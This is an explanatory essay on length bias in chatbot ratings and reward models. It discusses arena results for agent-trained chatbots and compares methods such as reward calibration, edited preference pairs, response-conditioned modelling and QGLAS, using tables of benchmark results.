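DeepSeek's chatbot gained 305 points relative to the reference in the raw ranking, and 172 of those points remained after the adjustment. Much of the added length was probably useful, since 21% of its answers in the first arena were shorter than 150 characters. That is barely enough space for one Git command and a sentence explaining it.

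But the agent changed much more than length. It trained the chatbot on a broad mix of data, including new code examples and 60 copies of the winning answers from its battles. It also instructed the chatbot, in a new system prompt, never to refuse a harmless request, and added a mild penalty on repetition. The chatbot's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 14.9 to 26.9. Step's chatbot gained 98 adjusted points with almost no change in length, so a chatbot could clearly improve in ways other than length.

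The adjustment may also have removed too little of the length bias. The length coefficient was 0.17 in the first arena, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.37, and 0.39 in the second. If the true value in the first arena was near the top of that interval, DeepSeek's terse chatbot should have had a higher adjusted rating there, and its later gain was smaller than 172 points. Even without this problem, the gain has a wide 95% range of about 30 to 310 points, based on a rough calculation from the published intervals that treats the ratings as independent.

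Eight of the ten chatbots narrowed their adjusted gap, but this is limited evidence that the votes helped. All ten gaps are measured against NVIDIA's chatbot, so an error in its first rating would shift them all together. No agent had three extra days without the votes, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

Across the ten chatbots, the change in median length and the change in the adjusted gap have a rank correlation of 0.61, which is slightly too low to be statistically significant with ten models. We would expect a positive correlation if longer answers were more useful, but also if the adjustment left some bias in the ratings. Kimi's chatbot is an exception, since its answers became about a fifth longer and its adjusted gap widened slightly.

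The median answer from Astra's chatbot instead shrank by 41%. The chatbot fell 72 points further behind NVIDIA's in the raw ranking but stayed level in the adjusted one. A developer who watched only the adjusted rating would have seen no harm from the shorter answers.

The new version's answers may not have lost any quality. The agent had described its first version as "often verbose", and the new version did better on benchmarks. But in a short extra round after the second arena, NVIDIA's chatbot beat Astra's by 39 votes to 18. DeepSeek's chatbot also beat Astra's, by 18 to 10, although the adjusted ranking put Astra's 42 points ahead. About a third of the battles in this round used web search, and the ratings exclude those. The adjusted rating hid a real loss if voters missed content that Astra had cut, but it corrected a bias if they simply liked longer answers. To find out which, someone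 would have to compare what the old and new answers covered.

In a proper test of training towards an adjusted score, researchers would promise half of the agents a bonus based on the raw rating and the other half a bonus based on the adjusted rating. Raters who hadn't seen the votes would then list what each chatbot's answers left out.

### Subtracting length from the reward

Developers usually train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned to give longer answers higher scores, the chatbot will learn to write longer answers.

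*A Long Way to Go* (2023) tried several ways of weakening the link between reward and length, and found that few did so while keeping the reward model accurate. One method it tried was to balance the training data so that people had preferred the shorter answer as often as the longer one. On one dataset, reward was still strongly linked to length after balancing. On another, from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, a chatbot trained with the resulting reward model gave shorter answers than it had before that training, and still did better in preference comparisons.

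Accuracy here means agreement with recorded preferences. A reward model might lose accuracy when it can't use length because length is a real clue to quality. But if the recorded preferences are biased towards length, removing that bias will also look like a loss of accuracy.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct an existing reward model without retraining it. (This is a different team from the one behind RSI Arena.) They collect the reward model's scores for many answers, fit a smooth curve to the average score at each length, and subtract the curve:

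$$r_{\text{calibrated}}(x)=r(x)-\hat r(\text{length of }x)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the original score of answer $x$, and $\hat r$ is the average score for answers of about that length. The correction relies on an explicit assumption that true quality doesn't vary with length on average, which means $\delta$ is zero in the derivation. Otherwise the subtraction removes credit for thoroughness, just as style control does.

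Huang, Qiu and colleagues count it as a success that calibration reduces the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. But if better answers really do tend to be longer, even a perfect reward model's scores would correlate somewhat with length, and removing that correlation would make the rewards less accurate.

Results on RewardBench provide more independent evidence that the original scores were biased. RewardBench tests whether a reward model can identify the better of two answers, using fixed labels and no length-adjusted score. Calibration raised the average result of 33 reward models by 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for a simple penalty on every character. The largest loss for any one reward model was about a point.

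The training results are harder to interpret. Huang, Qiu and colleagues had two chat models write five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst of the five. They then trained the chat models to prefer the best answer to the worst, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table averages the results over both chat models and two reward models.

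| Training reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length, in characters | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 35.4% | 1,744 | 63.2 |
| Original | 52.2% | 2,328 | 58.9 |
| With a penalty per character | 58.0% | 1,726 | 60.4 |
| Calibrated | 60.5% | 1,826 | 60.7 |

The improvement in the first column is partly circular because the calibrated reward and the length-controlled win rate both deduct whatever correlates with length. A chatbot that learned to omit the warning about shared commits might lose little credit under either. Raw win rates or human votes would have given readers something to compare the adjusted score with.

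The eight benchmarks don't have this problem, and their results slightly favour calibration. Training with the original reward lowered scores by 4.3 points, and calibration recovered 1.8 of those points. But most of the benchmarks, such as the knowledge test MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K, have fixed answers, so they can't show whether the chatbots' ordinary answers became less complete.

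When the independence assumption fails, developers can set the method to subtract only part of the curve. This resembles the sensitivity analysis that Cinelli and colleagues recommend for hidden variables. It could preserve the credit for thoroughness, but only if the developer already knew how much of the curve was bias.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also estimates how reward varies with length, using a small model that learns the curve during training. This helps if the relationship isn't a straight line, but it doesn't show how much of the curve is bias rather than a real difference in quality.

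### Separating length from content

Another option is to train the reward model to separate length from content before using it to train other models. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal regularisation term to reward model training to make the scores depend less on spurious features such as length. The paper reports better results with this method than with a reward model that has a plain length penalty.

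The edited pairs that Kim and colleagues use come closest to solving the overadjustment problem. Training on pairs that differ in length pushes the reward model's $\lambda$ towards zero, and training on pairs that differ in content preserves its $\kappa$. With suitable pairs, the model would learn to score the 40-token Git answer about the same as its padded version. It would also learn to prefer a 360-token answer that covers all three cases to a padded one of the same length, whereas subtracting a length curve can't produce both results.

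Kim and colleagues report that their method reduces length bias and leads the trained chatbot to write more concise answers that focus on content. Conciseness alone doesn't show that the useful content survived, so the quality of the edits matters. If an editor removes the warning about shared commits from an answer and labels the two versions as similar in content, the reward model learns to give the warning no credit. In the style experiment by Ji and colleagues, about 7% of the rewrites meant to preserve the substance failed to do so.

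*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats length as something a user can ask for. The researchers had noticed that fine-tuned models often ignore explicit length instructions. They used extra examples to train a version of the Bradley–Terry model to distinguish people's preferences about content from the length the prompt asks for. They report that this reduced length bias and improved how well models followed length instructions, across several models and datasets.

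This suits a developer with a fixed limit, who can state the length and compare how well models use it. It also avoids treating every long answer as suspect, because a user who asks for a full explanation has made length part of the task. But the user with the Git question didn't specify a length, and the chatbot still has to work out that the question has three cases.

### Letting quality set the direction of training

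The most recent method leaves the reward model unchanged and changes how training uses its scores. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, study reinforcement learning in which a model writes 16 answers to each prompt. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The distance between an answer's score and the average is called the answer's advantage.

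Many methods for controlling length add a length penalty or bonus to the scores before training averages them, which can turn a positive advantage into a negative one. The table shows invented scores for the four versions of the Git answer from the proposed trial, with their advantages before and after a penalty of 0.12 per 100 tokens.

| Answer | Tokens | Quality score | Advantage | Advantage with length penalty |
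|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main command only | 40 | 0.50 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Main command, padded | 360 | 0.60 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| All three cases, tight | 150 | 0.78 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| All three cases, wordy | 360 | 0.80 | +0.13 | −0.03 |

With the penalty, training makes the answer that leaves out two cases more likely and the most highly rated answer less likely. Weng and colleagues applied an earlier method, GR³, to stored answers to measure how often such reversals happen. GR³ reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages when quality was scored on a graded scale, but only 0.3% when it was scored as pass or fail.

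Their own method, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus only to answers that are above average in quality and shorter than the mean length of those above-average answers. In the table, only the 150-token answer gets the bonus, and the other three advantages don't change. The bonus is larger when the above-average answers have similar quality scores and smaller when their scores clearly differ.

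Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with GR³ and with GRLC, another method that adds length to the reward. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at settings that shorten its output by about a third.

| Training | Instruction following | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 3,792 |
| Quality reward only | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 32.0 | 4,207 |
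| GR³ | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 29.2 | 2,824 |
| GRLC | 24.8 | 20.1 | 42.5 | 29.1 | 2,877 |
| QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 32.3 | 2,845 |

QGLAS kept 102% of the average improvement from quality-only training, while GR³ and GRLC each kept about 75%. On GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model, QGLAS kept 98% and the other two about 70%. With two other sources of quality scores, both based on LLM judges, QGLAS kept 99% of the improvement while cutting length by 28 to 29%.

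On both models, QGLAS scored slightly below quality-only training on instruction following and hard prompts, and above it on creative writing. Missing a requirement is more likely to matter in the first two categories, so training with QGLAS may have removed some useful content. But the losses are only about a point, and Weng and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash only once with each method.

Avoiding reversals matters, but it doesn't explain the whole result. When Weng and colleagues corrected the reversed advantages in GR³ and changed nothing else, the corrected version kept 80 to 87% of the improvement, depending on the correction. A version of QGLAS with a fixed bonus, which never reverses an advantage, kept 82%.

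QGLAS protects thoroughness by relying on the reward model, so it also keeps the reward model's biases. If the padded Git answer had scored 0.70, it would have been above average and training would have encouraged it, although QGLAS would still have favoured the 150-token answer. Combining QGLAS with a reward model trained on edited pairs, as Kim and colleagues propose, might deal with both problems.

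The reliability of the quality results depends partly on how the tests were scored. IFBench, the instruction-following test, checks answers with programs, so a preference for length can't affect it directly. The other two tests use Arena-Hard's LLM judge and can be scored with or without style control. Without it, a judge that favours length would have penalised QGLAS's shorter answers, which would make its results more impressive. If style control was used, the test would be partly circular, like the length-controlled win rates in the calibration study.

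The token counts also include the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Many of the tokens that QGLAS cut may have come from this reasoning, in which case the answers users read could be nearly as long and padded as before.
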